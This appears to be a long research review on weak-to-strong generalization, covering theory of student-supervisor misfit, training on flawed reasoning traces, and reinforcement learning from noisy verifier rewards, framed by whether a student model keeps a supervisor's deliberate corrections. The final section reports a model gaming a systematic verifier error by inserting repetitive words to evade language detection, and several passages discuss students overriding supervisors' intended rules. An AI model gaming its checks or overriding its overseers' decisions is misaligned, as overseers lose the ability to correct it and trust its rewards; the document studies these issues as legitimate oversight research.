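*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) gives a theorem about how much the student gains. The theorem shows what a researcher has to assume before calling disagreement with the supervisor an improvement.

Let $w$ be the function that produces the supervisor's labels, $t$ the true target, and $V$ the set of functions the student can reach. The student learns $p$, the function in $V$ with the smallest average squared difference from $w$. This difference, written $\|p-w\|^2$, is the misfit, the part of the labels that the student fails to fit.

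Charikar and colleagues assume that $V$ is convex, meaning that the student can reach every mixture of two functions it can reach. This holds, for example, when training adjusts only a model's last linear layer. They also assume that the target $t$ lies in $V$. The student could then move a small fraction $\lambda$ of the way from $p$ towards $t$ without leaving $V$. Since $p$ is already as close to $w$ as possible, this step can't bring it any closer:

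$$\|p + \lambda(t-p) - w\|^2 \ge \|p-w\|^2$$

Expanding the left side, dividing by $\lambda$ and letting $\lambda$ shrink to zero gives $\langle t-p,\, p-w\rangle \ge 0$. The supervisor's error is

$$\|t-w\|^2 = \|t-p\|^2 + \|p-w\|^2 + 2\langle t-p,\, p-w\rangle$$

The last term is not negative, so

$$\|t-p\|^2 \le \|t-w\|^2 - \|p-w\|^2$$

The student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the misfit. Charikar and colleagues found that the gain closely matched the misfit in experiments on synthetic data and on predicting molecular properties.

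The assumption that $t$ lies in $V$ is crucial. Suppose there are two directions and the student can express only the first, so it always gives 0 in the second. If the weak labels are $(3.4, 2)$, the student learns $(3.4, 0)$, and the misfit is $2^2 = 4$.

| What the supervisor meant | Supervisor's squared error | Student's squared error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(3, 0)$ | 4.16 | 0.16 | Gain of 4 |
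| $(3, 2)$ | 0.16 | 4.16 | Loss of 4 |

The student drops the 2 in both rows. That is right in the first row, where the 2 was a mistake, but not in the second, where the supervisor wanted it. The labels, the trained student and the misfit are the same in both rows. The student also copies the error of 0.4 in the first direction each time, because it can express that error.

Charikar and colleagues also have a version of the theorem for targets slightly outside $V$, with an extra error term that shrinks as the target gets closer to $V$. This version doesn't help here, because the target in the second row is as far from $V$ as the labels are.

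They also raise the possibility of looking for weak supervisors with a large misfit to the student. That makes sense if the misfit consists of mistakes, but if it consists of wishes the student can't represent, this would select the supervisors the student serves worst.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives an exact formula that covers both rows. For a student that projects its labels onto a linear space, as in this example, the gain equals the part of the supervisor's error that the student can't express, minus the part of the target that it can't express. The gain is $4 - 0$ in the first row and $0 - 4$ in the second.

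They also prove that unlabelled data can't be used to determine which case applies. In their example, the inputs, weak labels and trained student are identical under two possible targets. The student's squared error is 1 higher than its supervisor's under one target and 3 lower under the other. Without any labels known to be correct, no procedure can guarantee more than a 50% chance of correctly telling whether training helped. Some trusted labels would resolve the question, and the number needed depends partly on how close the student's error is to the supervisor's. This is the weak-to-strong version of the earlier problem of inferring a supervisor's intent from behaviour alone.

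A large language model can represent a rule such as rounding down, so a hard limit on what it can express is probably the wrong explanation. But some theories rely on softer limits. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* lists heavier regularisation (a penalty on complicated solutions) and early stopping among the usual explanations for the student's advantage. In the example, suppose the student has learned a fraction $s$ of the second direction, so that it gives $(3.4, 2s)$. Its squared error is $0.16 + 4s^2$ if the supervisor meant $(3,0)$, and $0.16 + 4(1-s)^2$ if the supervisor meant $(3,2)$.

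As training continues from $s = 0.25$ to $s = 1$, the student's error rises from 0.41 to 4.16 in the first case and falls from 2.41 to 0.16 in the second. Stopping early helps avoid a weak supervisor's mistakes, but the supervisor may be stopping before the student has learned the correction.

### What pretraining contributes

Yao and colleagues explain the student's head start with a simplified model in which pretraining finds the main direction of variation in unlabelled data. If this direction is close enough to the target, and the supervisor isn't too biased, training on weak labels moves the student closer to the target. A student that starts from a random direction fails even with correct labels.

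They prove an upper limit on the student's expected squared distance from the target. As training goes on, this limit falls towards

$$\frac{7\delta G}{\mu} + \frac{2\phi^2}{\mu^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the step size, $G$ measures the noise in the updates, and $\mu$ measures how strongly correct labels would pull the student towards the target. The supervisor's bias, $\phi$, is the largest systematic difference between the pull of its labels and that of correct ones. Smaller steps reduce the first term but not the second. Halving the supervisor's bias reduces the second term to a quarter of its size.

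The proof assumes that the main direction in the pretraining data aligns well with the target. This is plausible for common concepts. The assumption can fail if the supervisor wants something that pretraining doesn't favour, and then there is no guarantee that the student will get close to what the supervisor wants.

Yao and colleagues also tested 154 versions of the language model Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved at different points in pretraining. They trained each one on a smaller model's judgements of helpfulness or harmlessness. On helpfulness, roughly the first 15 versions of Pythia failed to beat their supervisor, while later versions beat it before performance levelled off. Students did better when a simple linear classifier could detect the concept in the pretrained model's internal activations. For Pythia on harmlessness, the classifier's accuracy accounted for about 90% of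 the variation in the students' results.

These results show that pretraining matters, but the weak labels also contribute. Burns and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the activations of large models, using correct labels, and got an average accuracy of 72%. When they first fine-tuned the models on weak labels, the same kind of classifier reached 78%, so training on flawed labels had made the correct concept easier to find.

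Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, offer a theory of how this could happen. Their student is a small neural network. For each task, pretraining has given it a limited set of directions that contains the right one, and it learns which one that is from the weak model's outputs. It needs far fewer examples this way, because the number required depends on the size of that set and not on the full size of the input.

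The supervisor influences the student in this model, because the guarantee only brings the student's error down to a level that depends partly on the weak model's own error. The student also retains what it has learned about other tasks, as long as enough of its neurons are devoted to them, whereas ordinary fine-tuning can make it forget tasks that resemble the new one. I think this is a reasonable compromise between the two readings, in which the prior determines the options and the supervisor's labels select one.

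It also suggests that a correction should be easy when the supervisor wants a different option from the same set, because the supervisor can point to that option. A correction that depends on something outside the set would be hard for the student to learn. Awano and Suzuki assume that the student generates its own training inputs and that nearly all of them lie inside the set, so it would rarely see an example on which the correction made a difference.

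### Choosing which labels to believe

Some methods don't use all of the weak labels. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, train the student to predict whether it knows the answer to a question, using other datasets with correct answers. If the predicted probability is above 0.8, they replace the supervisor's label with the student's own answer. They keep the other weak labels but adjust them slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

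With GPT-2 as the supervisor and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as the student, PGR on three question-answering datasets was as follows.

| Method | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 46.0% | 3.9% | 21.4% |
| Confidence loss | 61.0% | −10.8% | 27.5% |
| Selective labels | 64.8% | 14.9% | 35.2% |

On BoolQ, the student trained with the confidence loss performed worse than its supervisor. The selective method performed best of the three on every dataset, which is a sensible result when the goal is correct answers.

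This method would be a terrible way to teach the billing rule. A capable student would be confident that it could calculate the price of 50 items with a discount, and its arithmetic would be correct, so the method would replace the company's labels with standard answers before training began. Correction uptake would be close to zero no matter how consistent the labels were. Lang and colleagues train their classifier only on knowing the answer to a question, which is different from knowing what the supervisor wants.

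In a related approach, EleutherAI trained simple classifiers on the student's activations and removed the 10% of weak labels that disagreed with them most. This did worse than ordinary training. It would also have removed many deliberate corrections, since these are the labels most likely to conflict with what the student already represents.

Supervisors become less reliable on unfamiliar material. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) used an image classifier that had been trained on normal photographs to label corrupted ones for a stronger student. For 11 of the 19 types of corruption, the student performed worse than its supervisor. So a strong student can't always make up for bad labels, even when the correct answer is the only goal.

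RAVEN combines several weak supervisors and learns how much weight to give each one. Training starts with examples that all the supervisors agree on, then moves to the full dataset and adjusts the weights to fit the student's predictions. The most accurate supervisor usually ended up with the highest weight, although training never used the correct labels.

Agreement is less useful when only one supervisor knows about a change. Suppose only one of five people labelling invoices has heard about a new rounding rule. The first stage would leave out every example where the rule matters. By the second stage, the student would have learned standard arithmetic, and the weights would probably shift towards the four people who also use it. Jeon and colleagues designed the first stage to stop the student from favouring whichever supervisor it already resembles, but here it would make that problem worse.

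### Training without a supervisor

The unsupervised method of Wen and colleagues relies entirely on the prior. They write that weak-to-strong training uses weak human supervision, whereas they "seek to ignore the weak human supervision altogether". Their method was 90.9% accurate on the test of common misconceptions and 77.0% accurate at checking mathematics solutions, both about one percentage point below training on correct labels.

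Wen and colleagues also found that the model's own labels worked better as examples in a prompt than randomly corrupted labels of the same accuracy. They suspect this is because the model's own labels fit its understanding of the task.

Wen and colleagues designed the test on poems about the sun to be impossible for their method. They told the model only to judge which poem was better and never gave it a label that expressed the preference for sun poems. Scoring at chance was therefore expected, and it doesn't show that a model would resist such a preference if someone taught it.

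Another of their experiments is more relevant to resistance. The algorithm starts from a few labelled examples, usually eight with random labels, and can revise those labels. When the researchers made all the starting labels wrong on the misconceptions test, accuracy fell only moderately, because the algorithm gradually corrected them. But if a supervisor had used the starting labels to express an unusual preference, the algorithm would presumably have changed those too, as if they were errors.

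*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to trust the prior in this way. It treats the search for mutually consistent answers as regularisation towards the pretrained model. It argues that a pretrained model is the best prior available in practice, because it has learned from the largest sample of data and so comes closest to the process that generates it. This argument is good for questions that resemble the pretraining data, but much weaker for a company's private rule, which comes from a process that pretraining may never have sampled.

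Even on questions of fact, the most natural concept for the model may not be the truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested unsupervised methods and methods that train only on easy examples, using datasets with prominent features unrelated to truth. All of the methods performed worse on these datasets, and combining several predictors only partly helped. The methods were also often overconfident on normative questions, which ask what is good or right. Many deliberate corrections concern such questions, so a method that favors the student's answer when the student is confident could override the supervisor on questions the supervisor should decide.

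## Training on flawed reasoning traces

Unlike a yes-or-no label, which is either right or wrong, a reasoning trace contains many steps, and most of them may be correct even when the final answer is wrong. A student can therefore learn much from a flawed trace without learning its errors. Researchers often describe this as a difference between form and content. The form of a trace includes its length, the way the problem is broken into steps, and whether there are checks on the results. The content is the particular numbers, facts and formulas.

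### How a wrong trace can teach sound reasoning

Fine-tuning trains the student to predict each token (a word or part of a word) in a trace separately, from everything before it, including any mistake. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, give the example of multiplying $\frac{8}{4} \cdot \frac{12}{8} \cdot \frac{16}{12} \cdots \frac{2008}{2004}$. Each fraction equals $\frac{n+1}{n}$, with $n$ running from 1 to 501, and neighbouring terms cancel to leave 502. In the flawed trace, $n$ runs from 2 to 502 instead, which gives $\frac{503}{2}$.

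Every step after the wrong starting number is valid. The steps write out the product, cancel the right terms and reach the answer that follows from the premise. A student trained on this trace therefore learns from many correct steps for cancelling terms in a product, along with one error about where to start counting.

In the billing example, a supervisor might work out the discounted price as $2.241, miscopy it as $2.214, and correctly multiply that by 50 to get $110.70. Another trace would have a different slip somewhere else. Because the steps recur across traces and the slips don't, only learning the steps helps the student predict new traces.

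The company's rounding rule also recurs. Every trace it affects has a line that drops the fraction of a cent, and that line is as much a part of the form as the multiplication. So form may differ from content mainly in that nearly every trace shares it, which makes it easy to learn. If so, students should also learn errors in content that are regular enough.

### Wrong traces that work almost as well as right ones

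Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, had small models write one trace for each of a set of competition mathematics problems. They then fine-tuned larger student models on all the traces, only those with correct final answers, or only those with incorrect ones. The table gives average accuracy on five tests, four in mathematics and one in science.

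| Student | Supervisor | Before training | Incorrect traces only | All traces | Correct traces only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1.5B | 30.71% | 43.77% | 45.57% | 50.76% |
| 14B | 7B | 35.91% | 50.28% | 50.02% | 53.18% |
| 32B | 14B | 38.92% | 55.94% | 58.73% | 59.83% |

The 7B (7-billion-parameter) student gained 13 percentage points from traces that all ended in wrong answers, and finished well above its supervisor, which scored 30.86%. The two larger students also improved a lot from incorrect traces, but they finished close to their supervisors' scores of 50.47% and 54.71%.

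The supervisors had all been trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, so they wrote long, organised solutions. This training mattered more than their size. The student of a 32B supervisor without it scored 67.2% on the main mathematics test, below the 71.2% scored by the student of the 1.5B supervisor that had it.

A 0.5B supervisor was too weak to help unless its traces were filtered. On the same test, training on its unfiltered traces lowered the 7B student's accuracy from 60.2% to 52.0%, while training only on those with correct answers raised it to 69.2%. A student that fell back on its prior would have stayed at about 60% in both cases.

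This comparison used only one trace per problem, so the correct and incorrect sets covered different problems. Yu and colleagues mostly avoided this weakness by having a 4B model write 16 traces for each of 3,000 problems, which gave 22,222 correct traces and 25,778 incorrect ones. They trained four students, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, separately on each set. On mathematics, the students trained on incorrect traces reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct traces, and improved 94.7% as much over the untrained models.

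Individual models varied around these averages. With the standard training objective, one 4B student scored slightly higher after training on incorrect traces than on correct ones (43.2% against 42.8%). An 8B Llama model improved from 17.5% to 29.2% after training on correct traces but only to 26.7% on incorrect ones, a gain about a fifth smaller.

The researchers also tested students on the training problems themselves, graded against the true answers. A student trained only on wrong answers would have scored close to zero if it had memorised its traces. Instead, the 4B student's accuracy rose from 13.1% to 34.6%, compared with 36.4% after training on correct traces. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't measure error adoption, because the student still got about 65% of the problems wrong and its accuracy doesn't show how many of those wrong answers matched the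 ones in its traces.

The students may have been learning how to work through problems rather than learning the answers. To test this, Yu and colleagues trained a 14B model only on 643 problems that it could already solve in at least seven of eight attempts. It improved about as much as it did with 3,000 random problems. This fits the prior reading, since the student seems to have already had the necessary knowledge. But the supervisor had a large effect, because the student learned from the traces to use that knowledge in long, organised solutions.

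### Which parts of the form matter

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) took 4,618 correct traces from a strong reasoning model, altered either their form or their content, and trained a 32B student model on each version. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics tests.

| Training traces | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the student before training) | 56.7% |
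| Correct and unaltered | 66.3% |
| An equal number of traces with wrong answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving only the written-up solution | 49.5% |

Scrambling the order of the steps removed all the benefit of training, while randomising most of the digits removed less than half. Li and colleagues conclude that structure matters and the content of individual steps has little effect.

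A short calculation suggests why the result for randomising all digits doesn't fit that conclusion. If a program replaces 70% of the digits with random ones from 0 to 9, the right digit appears in 37% of places (30% untouched, plus 7% by chance) and each wrong digit in 7%. The right digit is about five times as common as any other, so a student that writes the most probable digit will be correct. If the program replaces every digit, all ten are equally common, and the student can do no better than guess at random.

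The student could do arithmetic well before this training, but fewer than 5,000 examples were enough to make it stop. Individual errors in the traces followed no rule, but the traces were consistently unreliable because none of their digits were related to the problem. The student's strong prior didn't protect it from such a consistent pattern.

Example traces seem to help by showing checking and backtracking, not simply by being long. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 3B Llama model on example traces, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct solutions to a number game, such as combining 25, 30, 3 and 4 to make 32. Traces with checking and backtracking led to a large improvement, even when every solution in them was wrong, and the wrong solutions worked as well as correct ones. Traces of the same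 length filled with placeholders left the model at about 30–35% accuracy, roughly where it ended up without example traces.

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) went further and removed any connection between trace and problem. They trained small models to find paths through mazes, using examples that each contained a maze, a log of a standard search algorithm exploring it, and the correct path. In one version of the data, they paired every maze with the log for a different maze.

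On mazes like those in training, models trained only on the correct paths solved 10.0%, models trained with matching logs solved 79.9%, and models trained with swapped logs solved 83.3%. On one unfamiliar type of maze, models trained with swapped logs solved 11.7%, while those trained with matching logs solved none.

These models started from random weights, so they could not have relied on pretraining. They also had not learned what a correct log looks like, because none of the logs they wrote for mazes they solved were valid. Those logs would have been useless to a supervisor who cared about the logs themselves. The models learned to find paths by training on correct paths, and the meaningless logs somehow helped. So a student can do well after training on bad traces without recovering the supervisor's intent or relying on pretraining.

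### When the errors get through

*Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* provides the most direct evidence that errors in traces can do serious harm. The researchers collected wrong solutions from a 1B model and identified six common types of error. They then wrote a program that inserted one such error into a correct solution to a school mathematics problem and recalculated everything after it. They corrupted between 10% and 100% of the training traces this way and fine-tuned the same 1B model on each resulting dataset.

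Accuracy fell steadily as the share of corrupted traces rose, from 43.61% with none to 13.80% when every trace was corrupted. A problem counted as solved if at least one of two attempts was right. In the worst version, the student solved almost no problems. The averages include versions with a correct trace and a wrong final answer, so they don't measure the effect of bad reasoning alone.

Some of the inserted errors followed a fixed rule, such as swapping addition with subtraction and multiplication with division. Others were partly random, such as replacing a number with a random one between 1 and 1,000. All six types lowered accuracy, which seems to be evidence against the idea that students don't learn irregular errors. But even the random errors were partly regular, because the program always put them in the first equation or always in the last, depending on the version. A student could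 learn to make something up at that point, much as the 32B student learned to write random digits.

The traces were also short. The paper's example has two equations, so a single error affects much of the reasoning. By comparison, the incorrect traces of Yu and colleagues averaged well over a thousand tokens.

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, tested how much sound reasoning the training data must contain for a model to improve. They trained a 2B model on competition mathematics using traces from a 27B model. Its accuracy reached 23% with correct-answer traces, 19% with ordinary wrong-answer traces, and 17% with correct solutions written by people. They then asked the 27B model for completely flawed reasoning, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed this with the correct traces. Accuracy was 18% when a quarter of the traces were completely flawed, 14%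 at a half, 12% at three quarters and 8% when all of them were. The model had scored 12% before any training, so training only on completely flawed traces made it less accurate.

The invented formulas presumably varied from problem to problem, so there was no single false rule to learn. The damage probably came from having little or no sound reasoning left to imitate. *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training* (2025) found a similar effect in two-step problems with errors only in the second step. Models learned the first step well and the second less well, but still generalised as long as the share of errors stayed within a certain range.

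Chandra and colleagues also read ten of the 27B model's traces with wrong answers and ten with correct ones. Six of the wrong-answer traces had only minor problems, and four of the correct-answer traces were fundamentally flawed. In one of those four, the model double-counted some course combinations and reached the right total by chance. The sample is small, but it suggests that sorting traces by final answer is a poor way to separate good reasoning from bad. The wrong-answer traces may work so well partly because they aren't much worse than the correct-answer ones.

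### Errors that a supervisor wants the student to learn

Research on simulated pupils is less ambiguous, because the supervisor wants the model to make the mistakes. *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* used false algebra rules, such as expanding $b(cx + d)$ to $bcx + d$. A program applied each rule consistently and wrote out the steps. Three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters learned to reproduce the misconceptions, even though all three must have seen far more correct than incorrect algebra in pretraining.

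When the training data contained only the wrong final answers, the models didn't learn the misconceptions, however many examples they saw. The researchers think this is because a bare answer doesn't show where the error enters the solution. The same may well be true of deliberate corrections. The label $112.00 differs from the standard answer by five cents but doesn't show why, while a trace with the line "$2.241, rounded down to $2.24" shows exactly what to do differently. A supervisor who wants to teach the rounding rule should probably write out the steps.

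The models could also learn ten misconceptions at once and still solve problems correctly when asked to, so a model can learn a consistent error without losing what it already knew. But they didn't learn reliably from 5 to 80 examples per misconception, which is the number a teacher might collect from one class.

*Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) describes a related experiment in which a 3B model was fine-tuned to continue a pupil's flawed reasoning without correcting it. The model reached the pupil's own wrong answer 70.2% of the time, more often than any model that was only instructed to do so. Training can therefore reverse language models' tendency to drop errors when the supervisor consistently shows that the errors should stay.

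### Comparing the set-ups

The studies differ in several ways at once, and some of the differences could explain the results as well as regularity does.

| Study | Student | Source of the flaws | Regularity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 7B–32B | A smaller model's own mistakes | Probably low | Large gains |
| Yu and colleagues | 1.7B–8B | A 4B model's own mistakes | Low, often one local slip | Nearly as good as correct traces |
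| Li and colleagues, all digits | 32B | A program | Random values in every position | Accuracy close to zero |
| *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* | 1B | A program | Fixed position, with rule-based or random changes | Large losses |
| Chandra and colleagues, completely flawed | 2B | A 27B model asked to reason badly | No shared rule, but flawed throughout | Large losses |
| *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* | 4B–8B | A program | One fixed rule per misconception | Students learned the rule from written steps |

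Student size is one alternative explanation, since some of the largest losses were in the smallest students. But size can't explain all the results, because the 32B student lost nearly all its accuracy when every digit was random, and a 1.7B student did well when trained on naturally incorrect traces. The source of the traces may also matter, because a competent model's mistakes tend to occur in otherwise sensible solutions, whereas a program can insert an error wherever the researcher chooses.

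The amount of error is harder to separate from its regularity. *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning* (2022), which put worked arithmetic in a prompt and did no training, reports that irregular errors slightly lowered accuracy and systematic ones reduced it to nearly zero. But the systematic errors affected every step, while the irregular ones affected only a minority, so either difference could be responsible.

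These experiments suggest that students tend to drop scattered errors surrounded by sound reasoning, and to learn errors that recur in the same way or in the same place. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports a partly similar contrast between random and systematic errors in rewards. None of the experiments on traces varied the regularity of the errors while keeping the student, the source and the number of errors the same, so the conclusion is tentative.

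If it holds, the student should learn a deliberate correction that recurs throughout the traces, just as students learned a consistent change to the labels in the experiments of Burns and colleagues. The student would probably not learn a correction that appears only once, such as one changed fact in a single trace, because it would look like a slip.

### Correct rewards after flawed traces

In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, 1B students recovered their accuracy through reinforcement learning after being fine-tuned on corrupted reasoning traces. Each student trained on 7,473 school mathematics problems, with eight attempts per problem at each step and rewards based on correct final answers. Accuracy returned to about 60% regardless of the share of traces that had been corrupted. The lowest-scoring student finished only 1.83 percentage points below the one fine-tuned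 on correct traces.

The format of the fine-tuning examples mattered far more than their content. Reinforcement learning without prior fine-tuning reached only 35.00%. Fine-tuning first on eight three-line examples with false sums, such as $655 + 115 = 26$, raised the final result to 69.30%, compared with 60.71% after fine-tuning on the full set of correct solutions. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning teaches the layout of a solution and reinforcement learning then finds reasoning that works. They also suspect that long training on detailed solutions narrows what the student tries later.

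The students responded to supervision in both stages, so their recovery is not evidence that students ignore it. The corrupted traces harmed them in the first stage, and they changed a great deal in response to the accurate rewards in the second. A student insensitive to its supervisor would have stayed near its starting accuracy in both stages.

The same process could remove a deliberate correction. Suppose a company fine-tunes a student on traces that round down to the cent, then rewards it for matching an ordinary answer key. On problems where the company's rule changes the answer, the student earns a reward only when it uses standard arithmetic. Reinforcement learning would erase the rule just as it erased the inserted errors. To keep the rule, the company would have to include it in the answer key.

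A rule can also fade when rewards don't depend on it. Valmeekam and colleagues gave their maze models further training that rewarded only correct paths. For one model, which had learned from matching logs, this raised the share of mazes it solved from 56.2% to 89.1% on its own type of maze, but the share of its correct paths that came with a valid log fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The supervisor had taught the model to keep valid logs, and the model partly lost the habit once nothing rewarded it. A model trained on another type of maze kept nearly all of its logs valid, so this loss isn't inevitable.

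### Training on verified corrections

In all these experiments, students learned from whole traces. A supervisor could instead show the student how to recover from a particular mistake. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) includes a small pilot of this approach with two students, with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

The researchers started from problems that the student model solved only some of the time. A stronger model marked an error in each failed attempt and wrote an instruction for repairing it. A frozen copy of the student, given the worked solution and the instruction, then continued from the error. They kept only the continuations that reached the correct answer and made sense without the solution. They used these corrections to replace 25%, 50% or 100% of the updates in an existing training method.

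Training on more corrections made the student better at predicting corrections to problems it hadn't seen, but didn't reliably improve the solutions it wrote itself. When it had to continue from one of the marked errors, all three amounts of correction training gave lower accuracy than the existing method alone. When it started the problem afresh, some versions did slightly better, but not consistently. On a broader set of competition problems, replacing all the updates with corrections lowered accuracy by 7.25 percentage points for the 4B student and 2.42 for the 8B student, compared with no training.

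A larger study could well find a different result. The pilot tested only 25 and 20 new problems, and the students already solved 86–92% of them before training, so they had little room to improve. The corrections also led to answers the students could often find by themselves, rather than requiring them to adopt a rule they would otherwise reject.

Another of the researchers' experiments suggests one reason the training may not have worked. When given the worked solution, models of three sizes recovered from an earlier error in 74.5–88.5% of attempts. But when asked whether a partial solution was correct so far, the same models identified only 13.0–25.5% of those that contained an error. Evidently, they could reach the right answer by following the worked solution without noticing what had gone wrong. Training on such continuations shows a student model repaired solutions, but may not teach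 it to recognise errors in its own work.

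## Reinforcement learning from wrong or random rewards

In reinforcement learning, the supervisor only scores the student's attempts, so a wrong score makes an attempt more or less likely than it should be but doesn't give the student a false step to copy. Students can learn well from very unreliable scores, mainly because random errors cancel out over thousands of attempts.

### How random errors average out

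Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common training method. The student writes several attempts at a problem, often 8 or 16, and the verifier scores each one 1 or 0. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that attempt.

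The verifier can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive rewards a wrong answer, and a false negative fails to reward a correct one. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such mistakes. On MATH-500, a benchmark of competition mathematics, one rule-based verifier rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as the verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

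Let $\rho^+$ be the false-positive rate and $\rho^-$ the false-negative rate, and suppose that errors are random, meaning that they depend only on whether the answer is correct. A correct attempt then earns $1-\rho^-$ on average, and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$. Subtracting the group average removes whatever the two have in common, so the student learns from the difference:

$$J = (1-\rho^-) - \rho^+ = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

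For the two checkers above, $J$ is about 0.90 and 0.50. Some artificial cases show the full range.

| Verifier | Average score, correct attempt | Average score, wrong attempt | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Flips 40% of scores at random | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Flips 50% of scores at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Inverts every score | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use $J$ to predict how training will go. Let $p$ be the probability that the student answers a problem wrongly. In the simplest version of their model, where an attempt is either good or bad, $p$ changes at the rate

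$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the scores. Everything except $J$ is positive, so the student's error rate falls towards zero if $J$ is positive and rises towards 1 if $J$ is negative. Noise in the scores that doesn't change the sign of $J$ therefore affects how fast the student learns but not the error rate it approaches.

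With 40% of rewards flipped at random, a student that solves half of its problems learns five times more slowly than it would from an accurate verifier. A student that solves only 10% of them learns about eight times more slowly, because the flips also increase the spread of the scores, and GRPO divides by that spread.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a 3B model on 10,239 Python programming problems, with random errors added to the scores. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of the test problems on the first attempt.

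| False positives | False negatives | $J$ | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The direction of change fits the theory in every row. But the students with noisy scores were still behind when training stopped after 1,410 steps, so only the theory supports the claim that they would eventually catch up. False positives also seem to do more harm than false negatives at the same $J$.

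The last row is strong evidence against the idea that students simply keep to their priors. Working programs earned a point 50% of the time and broken ones 60% of the time, and this small difference made the student lose almost all of its ability. However, the true $J$ was probably lower than −0.1, because as the student got worse, it may have written more answers that ran over the length limit, which score zero. It is also easier to break a program than to correct one deliberately, since almost any change will break it but a correction usually requires one particular change.

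$J$ also depends on what counts as correct. Suppose a company scores billing answers by its own rounding rule, but the scoring program flips 40% of the scores at random. On the problem from earlier, an answer of $112.00 scores 0.6 on average and the standard answer of $112.05 scores 0.4. With the same scores and training, $J$ is 0.2 and the student is learning if we measure against the company's rule, but $J$ is −0.2 and the student is collapsing if we measure against standard arithmetic.

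Averaging therefore does not require inferring the supervisor's intent or having a strong prior. It removes random errors and preserves any consistent preference in the scores, whether or not the supervisor intended it.

### How much noise students tolerate

Gupta and Joshi's survey includes a 7B Qwen model trained with flipped scores on 40% of its questions. Its accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when the scores were accurate. When scores were flipped on 50% of the questions, the model learned nothing, as the theory predicts for $J = 0$.

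In this experiment, correct attempts at a flipped question scored 0 and wrong ones scored 1, so more attempts at the same question couldn't average out the error. The student must have relied on the other 60% of questions, which rewarded the methods that the flipped questions penalised. That works only if the student can't distinguish the two groups. If the flipped questions had all involved a discount, the student could have learned to treat discounts differently, which is what a company with an unusual billing rule would want.

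Other results in the survey are less encouraging. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30% of the scores were flipped, although the theory predicts only slower learning at that rate ($J$ = 0.4). In another study, flipping whole groups of scores at rates of up to 15% lowered performance by less than 2 points, but flipping 10% of individual scores lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. A third study, which used random flips with a fixed amount of training, found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.

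That third study also used a KL penalty, a common addition to the training objective that discourages the student from moving far from its starting point. Rad and colleagues show that the error rate then settles where the pull of the reward balances that of the penalty. A smaller $J$ weakens the reward's pull, so the student finishes closer to where it began, and noise does affect the final result.

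A KL penalty biases training toward the student's prior. This helps when the scores are misleading, but it also hinders deliberate corrections, especially of the behaviours that most need correcting. When the penalty is strong and the verifier accurate, Rad and colleagues' formula implies that a behaviour the student initially shows 1% of the time will move about 127 times less than one it shows 50% of the time.

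### Errors that students learn

Real verifiers often make the same mistake repeatedly. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* separates random errors, whose probability depends at most on whether the student's response is correct, from systematic errors, which depend on other features of the response. A student can learn to trigger or avoid a systematic error. The researchers trained a 1.7B Qwen model and a 7B OLMo model on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and added one kind of error at a time to an accurate verifier.

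Random errors at rates of 20% and 50% mostly delayed learning. Systematic false negatives also mostly delayed it, even in an extreme version where the verifier rejected every answer written in English. In that version, almost no answers earned a point at first. Then the Qwen model switched to Chinese and learned the arithmetic. The OLMo model inserted repetitive English words that kept the language-detection program from recognizing its answers as English.

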